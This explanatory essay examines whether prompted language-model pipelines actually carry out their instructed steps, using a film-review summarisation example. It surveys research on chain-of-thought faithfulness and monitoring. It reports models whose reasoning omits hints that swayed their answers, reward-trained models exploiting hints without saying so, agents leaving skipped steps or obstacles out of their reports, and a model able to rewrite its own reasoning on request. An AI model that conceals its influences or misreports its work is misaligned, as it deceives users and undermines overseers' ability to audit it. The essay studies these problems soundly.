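# Do Prompted LLM Pipelines Follow Their Instructions? Procedural Faithfulness and Input-Sensitivity Tests, with Summarisation as the Example

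## What a prompted pipeline is and how it can depart from its instructions

A prompted pipeline turns an input into an output through one or more calls to a language model, directed by instructions in ordinary language. People use such pipelines to summarise reviews, grade students' answers, sort customer complaints and vet business customers. The instructions usually lay out a procedure, a sequence of steps to carry out on every input. But a pipeline can skip steps, or carry them out without using the results, and still return an output that looks right.

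A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or fragment of a word at a time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes such systems from conventional software because they learn to do tasks from data, in this case a vast quantity of text, rather than from hand-written instructions. This is why a model might not follow a procedure it is given. A computer executes a line of code that counts labels, but the instruction "count the labels" becomes part of the text that a language model continues. Training makes it likely that the continuation will contain a count and that the count will be right, but the rest of the text and everything else the model learned in training also affect the continuation.

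*The Prompt Report* (Schulhoff, Ilie et al., 2024), a survey of prompting techniques, defines a prompt as an input that guides a generative model's output. Developers mostly write prompt templates, which are prompts with a slot for new input. The survey's example is a template for classifying a tweet as positive or negative, with a slot for the tweet.

### The film-review example

Put film reviews in place of the tweets and add two more steps, and the result is a small pipeline that will serve as the example throughout. It receives 20 reviews of one film, with these instructions:

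1. Label each review positive or negative.
2. Count the labels.
3. Write a short summary of the reviews whose tone matches the count.

At the start, 12 of the reviews are positive and 8 are negative. A fitting summary would report that most critics liked the film but a large minority disliked it. The set-up simplifies experiments by DeYoung, Martinez and colleagues (2023) in *Do Multi-Document Summarization Models Synthesize?*, in which models summarised critics' reviews from the website Rotten Tomatoes.

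The 20 labels and the count are intermediate results, which one step produces for later steps to use. The trace is the record of what the pipeline wrote and which tools it called before producing its output. A tool is ordinary software, such as a calculator or a database search, that the model can call. If the model writes out its 20 labels, they appear in the trace, but if it writes only the summary, the trace is nearly empty and a reader cannot tell from it whether the model labelled anything.

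Processing 20 reviews is a small task for a model. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested models on questions that amount to labelling every item in a long input and reporting statistics on the labels. Some of the inputs are film reviews, and 20 of these come to roughly 7,500 tokens (the words and word fragments that models process). On inputs of about that length, Gemini 3 Pro scored 91 out of 100 and GPT-5 scored 86. A failure in the example is therefore more likely to come from a step the model skipped or disregarded than from a task it can't do, though models do sometimes miscount.

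### Three ways of delivering the procedure

The developer can put all three instructions into one prompt, called a stepwise prompt, and have the model work through them in a single generation. Or the developer can build a prompt chain, which makes separate calls, passing the result of each to the next. The first call labels the reviews, the second counts the labels, and the third writes a summary from the count and the reviews. *Prompt Chaining or Stepwise Prompt?* (Sun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares the two methods on a different summarising procedure, in which the model drafts a summary, criticises the draft and then revises it. According to the paper, a stepwise prompt is easy to write but requires the model to generate one long, complicated output, while a chain lets the model concentrate on one job at a time but needs three full prompts.

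A chain also gives people access to the results between its steps. *AI Chains* (2021) introduced the idea of chaining, along with an interactive system in which users could change both the chain and its intermediate results. Users reported a greater sense of control and transparency. Anthropic's guide for developers, *Building effective agents*, notes that software can check an intermediate result before the next call. In the film example, a few lines of code could reject any list that does not contain exactly 20 labels.

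In an enforced procedure, ordinary software determines which step comes next. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, built one in which a server sends the model a single instruction and releases the next only after the model returns a result, so the model cannot look ahead. They call the alternative "advisory", meaning that the model has the whole procedure and controls the order of the steps.

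These arrangements overlap. A script that runs a prompt chain from start to finish already enforces the order of the steps. Software can also take over a whole step from the model, such as counting 20 labels. But enforcing the order does not control what the model does within a step. Schabert and Peters' server moves on when the model reports a result, and the model can report 20 labels whether it read all 20 reviews carefully or only the first few.

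### Three questions about one summary

The pipeline could return a summary with the right tone, mildly favourable, without carrying out all the steps. For example, it might stop after labelling 14 reviews and write the summary. Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, observed lapses of this kind on plain arithmetic procedures, where models answered too early or wrote out fewer steps than the prompt called for. Skipping a step is different from doing it badly. If the model mistakes a sarcastic review for praise and counts 13 to 7, it has followed the procedure but made an error.

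Now suppose the trace contains all 20 labels, followed by a correct count of 12 positive and 8 negative. The summary may still not depend on them, because the model may have set the tone from the general mood of the reviews. Reading the trace will not reveal this, since the labels, the count and the summary are all consistent. Testing for it requires an intervention, such as changing the labels and the count to 4 positive and 16 negative and having the model write the summary again. If the tone stays mildly favourable, it did not depend on the count.

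In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) define this idea precisely. Given an input X, an intermediate result M and a final decision Y, the output depends on M if task-relevant changes to M cause corresponding changes in Y while X stays the same. They choose tasks in which a fixed rule C computes the right decision from M, so every edited version M* has exactly one correct decision, C(M*). Before editing M, they check whether Y = C(M), that is, whether the model's decision agrees with its own intermediate result. Agreement is only weak evidence that Y depends on M, because the model may have reached Y by a shortcut, a route from input to output that skips the prescribed steps.

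In the film example, the model can take a shortcut. The third step needs the reviews as well as the count, because the summary has to report what critics liked and disliked. The model can therefore judge the tone again from the reviews instead of relying on the count. A developer could prevent this by withholding the reviews from the last call, but the summary could then report only the count.

The stated process, the model's own account of how it reached its output, can also differ from what the pipeline did. Suppose a user asks the pipeline how it wrote the summary. It replies that it labelled each review, counted 12 against 8 and chose the tone to match, but the trace shows that it stopped labelling at the fourteenth review. The reply is more text from the same model, and it is easy to produce because the prompt lists those steps. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, a series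 of intermediate explanations, before they answer. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that their written reasoning is generally more faithful than that of other models but still departs from what determines the answer, and that findings conflict across evaluation methods.

A pipeline can do well on one of these questions and badly on another. If it forms an overall impression, writes a mildly favourable summary and then reports that it went by overall impression, it has skipped the steps but described its process correctly. A pipeline can also label, count and set its tone by the count, as instructed, but misdescribe this by telling the user that it gave extra weight to the longer reviews. Procedural faithfulness covers whether the pipeline carries out the steps and whether its output depends on them, but not whether it describes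 its process accurately.

### Faithful to the procedure, faithful to the source, or simply good

Summarisation researchers also use "faithful" in a different sense, source faithfulness, which is the degree to which a summary contains only what its source supports. A pipeline can follow its procedure and still lack source faithfulness. For example, it might label and count the reviews correctly and match its tone to the count, but add that critics admired the soundtrack, which no review mentions. Conversely, a summary that the model wrote from a general impression, without labelling any reviews, may contain only what the reviews support.

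Output quality is a separate matter, and better intermediate results don't guarantee it, as Sun and colleagues' experiment with GPT-3.5 shows. Critiques from the stepwise prompt scored 52 out of 100 on a measure that combines factual accuracy and coverage, while critiques from the chain scored 25. Yet the chain produced better final summaries, which won 21 of 100 comparisons with a GPT-4 baseline, compared with 12 for the stepwise prompt. Sun and colleagues suspect that the stepwise prompt leads to a "simulated refinement process", in which the model puts errors into its draft to correct them later.

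The evidence for that explanation is thin. If the stepwise prompt leads models to make deliberate errors, its drafts should be worse than the chain's, but GPT-4's stepwise drafts won 34 comparisons against the chain's, lost 26 and tied 40. The models are also several generations old. Whatever the cause, the GPT-3.5 figures still show a gap between good critiques and good summaries.

### Why a correct output is not enough

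A pipeline can pass the 12-to-8 starting example without counting the reviews. It might write a mildly favourable summary of every film, which would also be right for splits of 11 to 9 and 13 to 7. Or the model might recognise the film from its reviews and repeat the reputation the film has in its training data.

Schabert and Peters measured how often something like this happens in office procedures, using a collection of industrial tasks with simulated tools. In one domain, which imitates the checks that firms run on business customers, between 31% and 49% of each model's correct answers came from runs that called none of the prescribed verification tools. For Kimi K2.5, the most capable of the four models, the figure was 48%. These answers would all count as successes in an ordinary accuracy score. This domain is an extreme case; across 12 domains, correct answers from runs that used fewer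 than half of the expected tools made up 2.1% to 4.5% of all trials when the model had the whole procedure in its prompt. The measure is also lenient because it covers only which tools the model called, so a run that called every tool but ignored the results would count as compliant.

Whether a pipeline followed its instructions matters little to someone who has read the 20 reviews and just wants a correct paragraph about them. An auditor does need to know, because a correct verdict on a business customer is no evidence that anyone checked the customer. According to Schabert and Peters, organisations need not only the outcome but also the ability to predict how a process will run, know which process ran, and inspect it step by step.

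People who edit intermediate results rely on the output to reflect their edits. Somov and colleagues give the examples of a doctor who corrects an item on a diagnostic checklist and a teacher who adjusts a score in a grading rubric, both expecting the decision to change accordingly. In the film example, an editor might notice that three of the "positive" reviews are sarcastic and relabel them, changing the count from 12 positive and 8 negative to 9 and 11. If the summary still leans favourable, the correction has had no effect, and the editor may not realise it.

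Other people will run the pipeline on inputs that nobody has checked. They can rely on its record of correct outputs only if whatever produced those outputs will keep working. The pipeline that repeats a film's reputation will do well on famous films and badly on one that opened last week. If the reviews split 8 favourable to 12 unfavourable, the pipeline that is always mildly favourable will fail.

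People who build and study prompted pipelines disagree about what can provide that reassurance. Some think a written procedure and the trace it leaves show how the pipeline made its output. Others think the procedure is only one influence on the output and competes with the raw input and tendencies learned in training. A third group ignores the inner process and judges a pipeline by whether its output changes when the input changes in ways that matter, and stays the same otherwise.

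## The view that a written procedure shows how the output was made

People often trust a result because they know how someone produced it. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its deployment plan and what its modules did, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. Ought's *The spectrum* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, uses this example to argue that people can trust AI systems on the same basis. Ought is a research organisation that developed Elicit, an AI assistant for reading academic papers.

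The essay contrasts two ways of supervising a machine-learning system. Under outcome supervision, developers adjust the whole system according to how good its final results are. Under process supervision, they break the task into steps that people understand and judge each step by whether it does its own job. For example, someone reviewing the literature on whether iron supplements would help a particular person clarifies the question, searches for papers, checks each study's relevance, design and risk of bias, discards the studies that fail and summarises the rest. Anyone who can see that the reviewer did all this has grounds for trusting the answer without already knowing it.

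Ought gives two reasons for judging a system by its process rather than its outcomes. First, the outcomes of long-range forecasts and policy decisions arrive late or never, so there is little besides the process to judge. Second, a system optimised for a score may learn to exploit flaws in the score. If raters reward film summaries for sounding authoritative, training will produce summaries that sound authoritative, whether or not the system counted anything.

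A component may not do what its name suggests. The game-playing system MuZero has a component called a dynamics network, which looks like a model of how the game unfolds. But its developers trained all the components together to win, so the network need not represent the game in a way people can interpret. Ought therefore wants developers to optimise each component for its own role. A prompted pipeline only partly meets that condition. The developer assigns the roles in the prompts, but usually to a general-purpose model that another company trained, and that training may well have rewarded final answers.

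### Reading the steps and repairing them

Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023), in *Iterated Decomposition*, describe how Ought put the idea into practice. A developer starts with a crude pipeline, runs it on inputs with known answers, opens the trace of each failure, finds the step that went wrong and rewrites or subdivides it. One task was to decide from the report of a medical trial whether the trial used a placebo, and to describe the placebo. The starting pipeline picked the most relevant paragraph and answered from it. For 71% of 48 trials, it was right about whether there was a placebo. The traces showed that in all 14 failures the trial had used a placebo, and the paragraph-picking step had missed the clearest statement of it. The final version reached 98%, and correct descriptions rose from 25% to 65% on a set of 20 trials.

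That version reached its verdict by two routes. In the first, the model considered each paragraph separately and the pipeline combined the answers. In the second, the model listed the groups of patients in the trial and judged whether any looked like a placebo group, which is how the researchers themselves read such papers. The traces recorded each route's verdict before the pipeline combined the two. They showed that nearly all the improvement came from the first route, while the second repeatedly gave the verdict "unclear".

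In *AI Chains*, Wu, Terry and Cai asked twenty participants either to rewrite harsh feedback as a friendly review or to make French flashcards. Each participant did the task once with a chain of editable steps and once with a single text box connected to the same model. The review chain split the feedback into problems, suggested remedies for each and then composed a paragraph. Two raters who did not know which method had produced each result preferred the chain's results 85% and 80% of the time. Participants rated their control at 6.2 out of 7 with the chain and 4.5 without it.

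Such ratings measure how much control people felt they had, which may differ from how much they actually had. But some participants saw their edits take effect. One renamed the category "types of interactions" to "places where conversation might occur" and found that the finished flashcards changed to match. This happened partly because the chain's last call translated the English sentences from the step before, so any change to those sentences had to reach the flashcards.

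### A checklist before the decision

Developers can also impose an order of steps within a single call. In schema-guided reasoning, the model fills in a template of named fields, with the analysis first and the decision last. *Schema-Guided Reasoning on vLLM* (2025), a practitioner's guide that credits the technique to Rinat Abdullin, calls the template a "cognitive checklist". Before the model picks each token, software rules out every token that would break the template, so the model cannot write a decision until it has put something in the earlier fields. For the film reviews, a template could require exactly 20 labels, each either "positive" or "negative", then two whole numbers, then the summary, but it could not ensure that the labels were right or that the numbers matched them.

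Templates of this kind seem to help. In *Attentive Reasoning Queries*, Karov, Zohar and Marcovitz (2025) had a customer-service system answer preset questions before each reply, such as whether a given rule applied and whether the system had already acted on it. The system succeeded in 90.2% of tests across 87 scenarios, compared with 86.1% when the model reasoned freely and 81.5% when it replied directly. The lead over free reasoning is small for a test of 87 scenarios. Karov and colleagues say the questions help because they make the model restate an instruction just before it needs it, and models recall recent text best.

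Advocates also value the filled-in fields as an audit record. In the guide's own example, a shop assistant that decides on discounts, the log contains a calculation (a $200 basket at a 20% margin yields $40 of profit) and a maximum discount of 15%. The calculation explains why the discount should not exceed 20%, but not why the model settled on 15%. Some developers don't keep the record at all. *SEAR* (2026), a system for evaluating requests to language models, puts a reasoning field first in its template to improve the values that follow, then deletes the reasoning before storing those values.

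### The argument from restricted context

These practices rest on an argument with three premises:

1. Each call sees only what its step needs.
2. People can read and correct each intermediate result.
3. Later calls have nothing else to go on.

If all of them hold, whatever the input contributes to the output has to pass through results that people can inspect. Let X be the reviews, M the count and Y the summary. When the last call receives only the count, the probability of a given summary is

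p(Y | X) = Σ p(M | X) · p(Y | M),

where the sum runs over the possible counts. The reviews affect which count the pipeline reaches, and after that only the count matters. Two films with 12 positive and 8 negative reviews will get summaries from the same distribution, however different the reviews are. If an editor corrects the count to 9 and 11, nothing in the last call contradicts the correction.

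When the last call also receives the reviews, the expression becomes

p(Y | X) = Σ p(M | X) · p(Y | M, X).

X now appears in the final factor too, so the model can take the tone directly from the reviews. People can still read and correct the count, but the correction may have less effect because the model also sees 20 reviews that contradict it. A schema filled in during one call has the same form, because the model can see the input while it writes every field.

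The last step needs the reviews, so even if a developer gives each call only what its step needs, the model can still base the overall verdict on the reviews instead of the count. One remedy is to split the step into two calls, one that writes a sentence about the verdict from the count alone and another that lists the critics' points from the reviews. Ordinary code then joins the two outputs. The list might still sound more positive or negative than the verdict, but the verdict would come from the count.

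Even when the reviews are withheld, the model can rely on the film's reputation, if the prompt names the film, or write something mildly favourable every time. In the earlier labelling step, if a single call labels all 20 reviews, their overall tone may affect how the model labels an ambiguous one. Twenty separate calls would prevent that, but nobody can read the process that produces each label. Splitting the task makes the unreadable parts smaller without removing them, and checking one label against one review is much easier than checking a summary against 20.

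Some recent systems follow this design closely. *CheckSupport* (2026), which fills in the reporting checklists that journals require, divides the work into four stages with separate calls and limits the information given to each call, partly to make the process auditable. *Natural-Language Policies to Executable Decisions* (2026) describes a system for pricing travel orders in which the model only extracts details and chooses among set options. Ordinary software calculates the price, and staff can override the model's choices at several points. In *LLM StructCore* (2026), a model extracts clinical information and a fixed program turns it into a completed form.

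### Sub-questions in separate contexts

*Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether restricting the context makes written reasoning more faithful. It compared three ways of having a model reason before answering a multiple-choice question. In chain of thought, the model reasoned step by step in its own way. In factored decomposition, it broke the question into sub-questions, answered each in a fresh context without the original question, and then answered the original question with the sub-answers in its context. An intermediate method also used sub-questions but kept everything in one context.

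One question was whether The Shins formed before Paramore. The sub-questions were when each band formed, and the answers were 1996 and 2004. A call that only has to find when The Shins formed contains neither the comparison nor any hint about which answer the user expects.

The researchers tested one model, built on the same base as Claude 1.3, on 1,200 questions from four collections. To see whether answers depended on the reasoning, they planted a mistake in one step, had the model redo the later steps and checked whether its answer changed. They also cut the reasoning short at each step and scored how much of it the model needed to reach its usual answer. To detect influences missing from the reasoning, they added a remark in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The model never mentioned the remark in its reasoning, so any loss of accuracy meant something unstated had affected the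 answer.

| | Chain of thought | Sub-questions, one context | Sub-questions, separate contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 86.0% | 85.6% | 81.8% |
| Answers changed by a planted mistake | 9.6% | 28.7% | 33.6% |
| Sensitivity to cutting the reasoning short (higher means more reliance) | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Accuracy lost to a suggested wrong answer | 21.3 points | 29.1 points | 9.2 points |

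Separate contexts scored best on all three measures of faithfulness, but most of the extra sensitivity to planted mistakes appeared even when the model answered sub-questions in one context. Separating the contexts made the clearest difference against the suggested answer, where sub-questions in one context did worse than ordinary chain of thought. This fits the argument from restricted context, because a call that never receives the suggestion can't be swayed by it. The protection was incomplete, perhaps because the final call still contained the original question. The benefit also didn't appear in every test. When the researchers instead made "A" the correct answer in every worked example, none of the three methods lost more than 3 points.

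Factored decomposition was 4.2 points less accurate than chain of thought, though it still beat answering directly after worked examples, which scored 79.7%. The model sometimes wrote sub-questions that made no sense without the original question, so removing context that can mislead a step can also remove context that the step needs. Ought worried about losses in accuracy like this one, and expected strong pressure to train whole systems for better final results, even if that made the steps harder for people to interpret.

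Later work has mostly examined reasoning models. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which models trained by reinforcement learning acknowledged relying on a hint less than 20% of the time. The paper itself finds that the difficulty of a task affects how much the written reasoning influences the answer. *RFEval* (2026) tampered with models' reasoning and found that average faithfulness ranged from 24% to 70% depending on the task. Scores were lowest on tasks where every step has to be right, which the paper attributes to models often correcting an error without writing that they had done so. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers lowered faithfulness in both model families compared, which is close to what Ought feared from outcome supervision. These results are evidence against trusting a single long generation, but they are less relevant to a chain whose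 later calls don't receive the input.

### What the view predicts

A reader cannot tell from a trace whether the model followed the written procedure. *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited* (2025) proposes a trace format that software can check for likely reasoning errors, but states that there is no general, scalable way to verify that a model followed a prescribed procedure. However, the view implies two testable predictions.

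Editing an intermediate result should change the output to match. Changing the film count from 12–8 to 18–2 should make the summary clearly favourable, and changing it to 10–10 should make the summary mixed. The planted mistakes in the 2023 experiment are weak evidence that outputs follow edits in this way, because the researchers counted any new answer, whether or not it followed from the mistake. The prediction is safest when the last call receives only the count. Somov and colleagues found that answers often fail to follow the edit when the last call also receives the input.

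Removing a step should also change the output. To test this in the film pipeline, an experimenter would delete the labels and the count from the last call, keep the reviews, and compare the summaries with those from the full pipeline over many films. If the two sets differed in tone no more than repeated runs of the full pipeline do, the labelling and counting had no detectable effect on tone.

*Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) made this comparison in reverse, by adding a step. GPT-4.1 had to sort items into categories whose definitions appeared only in the output template. Adding a reasoning field before the label raised its accuracy from 77.08% to 97.92%. The result does not show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote or benefited from writing something first, whatever the content. Giving it the reasoning from a different item would help to separate the two explanations.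 Ought's placebo pipeline is a likely counterexample to the prediction. Listing the groups of patients was a sensible step and the model carried it out, but the traces suggest that deleting it would have left the verdicts almost unchanged.

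## The view that a written procedure is only one influence on the output

In Ought's placebo pipeline, the model listed the groups of patients as instructed, but the list made almost no difference to the verdict. Some researchers expect this to happen often, because the input and the model's training also influence the output. In the summarisation example, the model may write the labels and the count in the trace as requested, but determine the tone of the summary some other way and then describe the prescribed steps to any user who asks.

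*Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes two roles that written reasoning can play. It can be part of the computation that produces the answer, or it can be a rationalisation that the model generates after the answer is settled and that has no effect on it. Many people read the reasoning as an explanation, but the words may be the same in both cases. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that of 1,000 recent papers that used chain of thought, 244 also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among the medical papers, the figure was 16 of 42.

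### Reaching the answer without the middle step

A model can answer the question "What nationality is the director of *Parasite*?" in two steps, by identifying the director as Bong Joon-ho and then recalling that he is South Korean. But *Parasite* is a Korean film, so if the title often appears near the word "Korean" in the training data, the model can answer correctly without identifying any director. This shortcut would fail on *Brokeback Mountain*, an American film whose director, Ang Lee, is Taiwanese.

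*Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on what happens inside models during multi-step reasoning, and such direct links from question to answer are one of its main themes. Researchers can look for the intermediate fact (here, the director) in the numbers a model computes between reading the question and answering it. A representation of that fact forms when the model reasons through the steps, but not when the question invites a shortcut. In one study in the survey, performance dropped by nearly a factor of three when the researchers removed the direct shortcuts.

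Another study in the survey examined edits to facts stored in a model. The edits often failed to carry through to multi-step questions, because some neurons linked the first item in the chain straight to the last. The editor who relabels three sarcastic reviews and finds the summary unchanged has a similar problem. Some models also take a shortcut in arithmetic by treating a series of operations as if their order didn't matter. This works while the problems follow a fixed template but fails when researchers shuffle the premises.

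In all these cases the model answers without writing anything down first. The survey gives only partial support to the idea that making it write out the steps would prevent the shortcut. Written steps serve as a kind of external memory, and some components of the model specialise in retrieving earlier results from the text. But researchers have also found models that work on the problem directly from the question while following the written steps, with the two routes merging in the later layers. If summarising works in the same way, a model that is writing out 20 labels may also be forming a direct impression of the reviews, and both can influence the tone of the summary. Pan and colleagues warn that much of this research uses small models and artificial tasks, so it is unclear how far it applies to the large models in commercial pipelines.

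### A correct sum and an incorrect account of it

Addition is a convenient case for comparing what a model does with its stated method, because the schoolbook procedure of adding the ones, carrying if necessary, and adding the tens is familiar. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark reverse-engineered three mid-sized models and found nothing like this procedure. The models represent each number as a position on a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining two such positions, a procedure they call the "Clock" algorithm.

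In 2025, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, which is how people add. It probably learned to add and to explain addition separately, and learned the explanation from text in which people describe their own method.

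The model answered in one word, so it wrote no steps that the answer could depend on. The case is therefore evidence about the stated process, such as the film pipeline's reply to a user who asks how it wrote the summary. It is weaker evidence about a trace, because if the prompt had told the model to write out the carrying before the answer, the answer might have depended on the written digits.

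### Hints that the reasoning doesn't mention

Most of the evidence about traces comes from experiments in which researchers plant an influence and check whether the model's reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues began this line of work in 2023. According to *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Turpin's team put worked examples in the prompt that were biased towards a particular answer. The models' answers followed the bias, but their reasoning gave other reasons and didn't mention it. Other cues included the position of the options and a suggestion from a supposed expert.

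The forum post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* criticises this literature, but it still describes Turpin and colleagues' experiment as a test and rejection of the simple picture in which the question produces the reasoning and the reasoning produces the answer. The argument from restricted context had the same problem when the last call could see the reviews.

In 2025, Anthropic ran a larger test on models trained to reason at length. Researchers asked each multiple-choice question twice, once plain and once with a hint pointing to one option. If the model switched to the hinted option, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. In a related experiment, models trained by reinforcement learning to exploit hints for reward mentioned doing so in fewer than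 2% of cases.

Young then repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The models switched to the hinted answer in 10,276 of the hinted runs. A judge model classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint in 69.7% of these. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and the number of parameters a model used explained very little of the difference.

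The rise from 25% to 70% should not be read as progress, because DeepSeek-R1 took both tests and its score also rose, from 39% to 74.8%. Young attributes that gap to more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledging one, and possibly an updated version of the model. Classifying Young's runs in a different way gives 82.6% instead of 69.7%. A "faithfulness" percentage is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the hint and the judge that produced it. In both tests, every model sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

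The kind of hint mattered a good deal:

| Hint in the prompt | Share of switched answers where the reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| Data tags attached to the question contain this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this answer through unauthorised access | 79.4% |

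Models mentioned the suspicious-looking hints most. A study of DeepSeek-R1 on 445 logic puzzles, which Young also cites, found a much wider gap, with the model acknowledging 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. The shortcuts open to a summariser, such as a film's reputation or the general mood of its reviews, look harmless, so they may well be among the cues that models rarely mention.

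Using a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers addressed to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young suggests that the models suppress what they have recognised. A more mundane explanation is that the prompt asked them to select an answer, not to explain it. Either way, someone who sees only the final summary knows much less about what influenced it than someone who can also read the reasoning trace.

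A further difficulty is that the newest models are better at changing their written reasoning on request. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* (2026) reports that OpenAI tested how well GPT-6 Astra could alter its own chain of thought when told to. On reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, it complied 60.9% of the time. Two earlier models managed this far less often, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% of cases and GPT-5.5 Thinking in only 1.7%. The company regards this ability as undesirable because people who monitor the model can rely less on what it writes. A developer who asks a prompted pipeline for 20 labels and a count wants the model to write them, but the better a model gets at producing any reasoning on request, the less the presence of that reasoning reveals about how it reached the output.

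### What agents leave out of their reports

Hint experiments are artificial, since few real pipelines include a professor's guess at the answer. Agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, provide more ordinary examples when they report on their own work. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, and its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, explained that the model was less reliable than GPT-6 Astra at telling users which steps it had and had not taken (Mother Jones, *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump*, 2026). Jain also described a tension between having models work unaided and having them take shortcuts to an easy answer, which people in the industry call "laziness".

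The problem persisted in a milder form in the next release. Its system card, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that both new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting their work.

Suppose the film pipeline has to fetch its reviews and five of the 20 fail to load. The model labels the other 15, counts 9 positive and 6 negative, and writes that most critics liked the film. The summary may be true, even of all 20 reviews, but the reader doesn't know that a quarter of them were missing. The trace would probably show the failed downloads, so someone who audits it could catch this omission, unlike an unmentioned hint, which is missing from the trace itself. Similarly, a run can produce a correct answer without ever calling the required tools, and its final report can still look in order.

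### How much the answer depends on the reasoning

The evidence so far shows that written reasoning can leave things out, but the reasoning may still affect the answer. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues tested whether it does, using a 175-billion-parameter model and eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They collected 100 chains of thought for each question and interfered with them in four ways.

Radhakrishnan and colleagues also used two of the tests in their experiment with sub-questions, cutting the reasoning short and planting a mistake in it. If the model gives the same answer with one sentence of reasoning as with all of it, the answer was settled before the rest of the reasoning. For both tests, Lanham and colleagues plotted how often the answer stayed the same against how much of the original reasoning was left, and used the area above the curve as a score. A score of zero means that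 cutting the reasoning or adding a mistake never changed the answer.

| Questions | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Score for cutting short | Score for planted mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 28% | 43% | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% | 43% | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 68% | 71% | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% | 96% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

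With the same model and the same prompting, the reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems but less than 10% of the time on three of the easier sets. The gain in accuracy from reasoning is a poor guide to how much the answers depend on it. Reasoning barely improved the logic scores, yet the logic answers depended on it more than those on any other set except algebra.

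In the other two tests, Lanham and colleagues looked for computation that the written reasoning did not show. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots to check whether the model only needed more tokens over which to compute, and accuracy did not improve. They also had another model paraphrase the reasoning to check whether its exact wording carried hidden information, and accuracy stayed about the same. The dots result may not hold for every model, since Pan and colleagues cite later work in which models solved complex problems while generating only filler.

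On seven of the eight sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer after reasoning more often than one with 175 billion did. On addition problems, where the researchers could control the difficulty, models relied less on the reasoning as they got larger and as the sums got easier. This suggests that a model relies on written steps when it can't solve the problem without them. If so, a step that affected the output of last year's pipeline may have no effect after a model upgrade, even though the trace looks the same.

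### The reply that necessary reasoning is informative

This pattern is also the basis of the main objection to the sceptical view. A model can use a simple hint such as "the answer is B" in a single pass, the computation that produces one token, without needing to write about it. Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that the known failures all came from cases like this, where the model could reach its answer without written reasoning, and that the reasoning can be monitored when the task requires the model to write it out.

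METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, tested a version of this in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025). Its researchers gave Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B mathematics problems that the models couldn't solve, each with a clue to the answer. They wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. An easy one contained the answer, while a harder one was an email exchange containing a brainteaser, which the reader had to solve before adding 4 to the result. The researchers also asked each model to decode the clues immediately, without written reasoning, and classed a clue as requiring reasoning if the model was right no more than 1% of the time.

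Across 21,272 runs with such clues, METR found three in which the model plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue, and the researchers weren't sure about those. They also built a detector that was given the model's reasoning but not the clue, and classified whether the model had used one. It caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged about 4% of those that didn't. It did nearly as well on clues that needed no reasoning.

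These results are strong, but they depend on a generous definition of faithfulness, under which reasoning passes if it either mentions the clue or shows all the major steps in decoding it. METR's example is a model that works out 7 + 8 × 2 in full while attributing the numbers to a dream. The earlier experiments tested whether the model mentioned the clue, and by that stricter standard the models were unreliable even on hard clues. The generous definition is arguably the right one for checking a procedure, since an auditor of the film pipeline needs to know whether the counting took place, not whether the model credits the prompt for it. The researchers also had to write a rather unnatural prompt to make the models use the clues, because Claude Sonnet 3.7 otherwise tended to ignore them.

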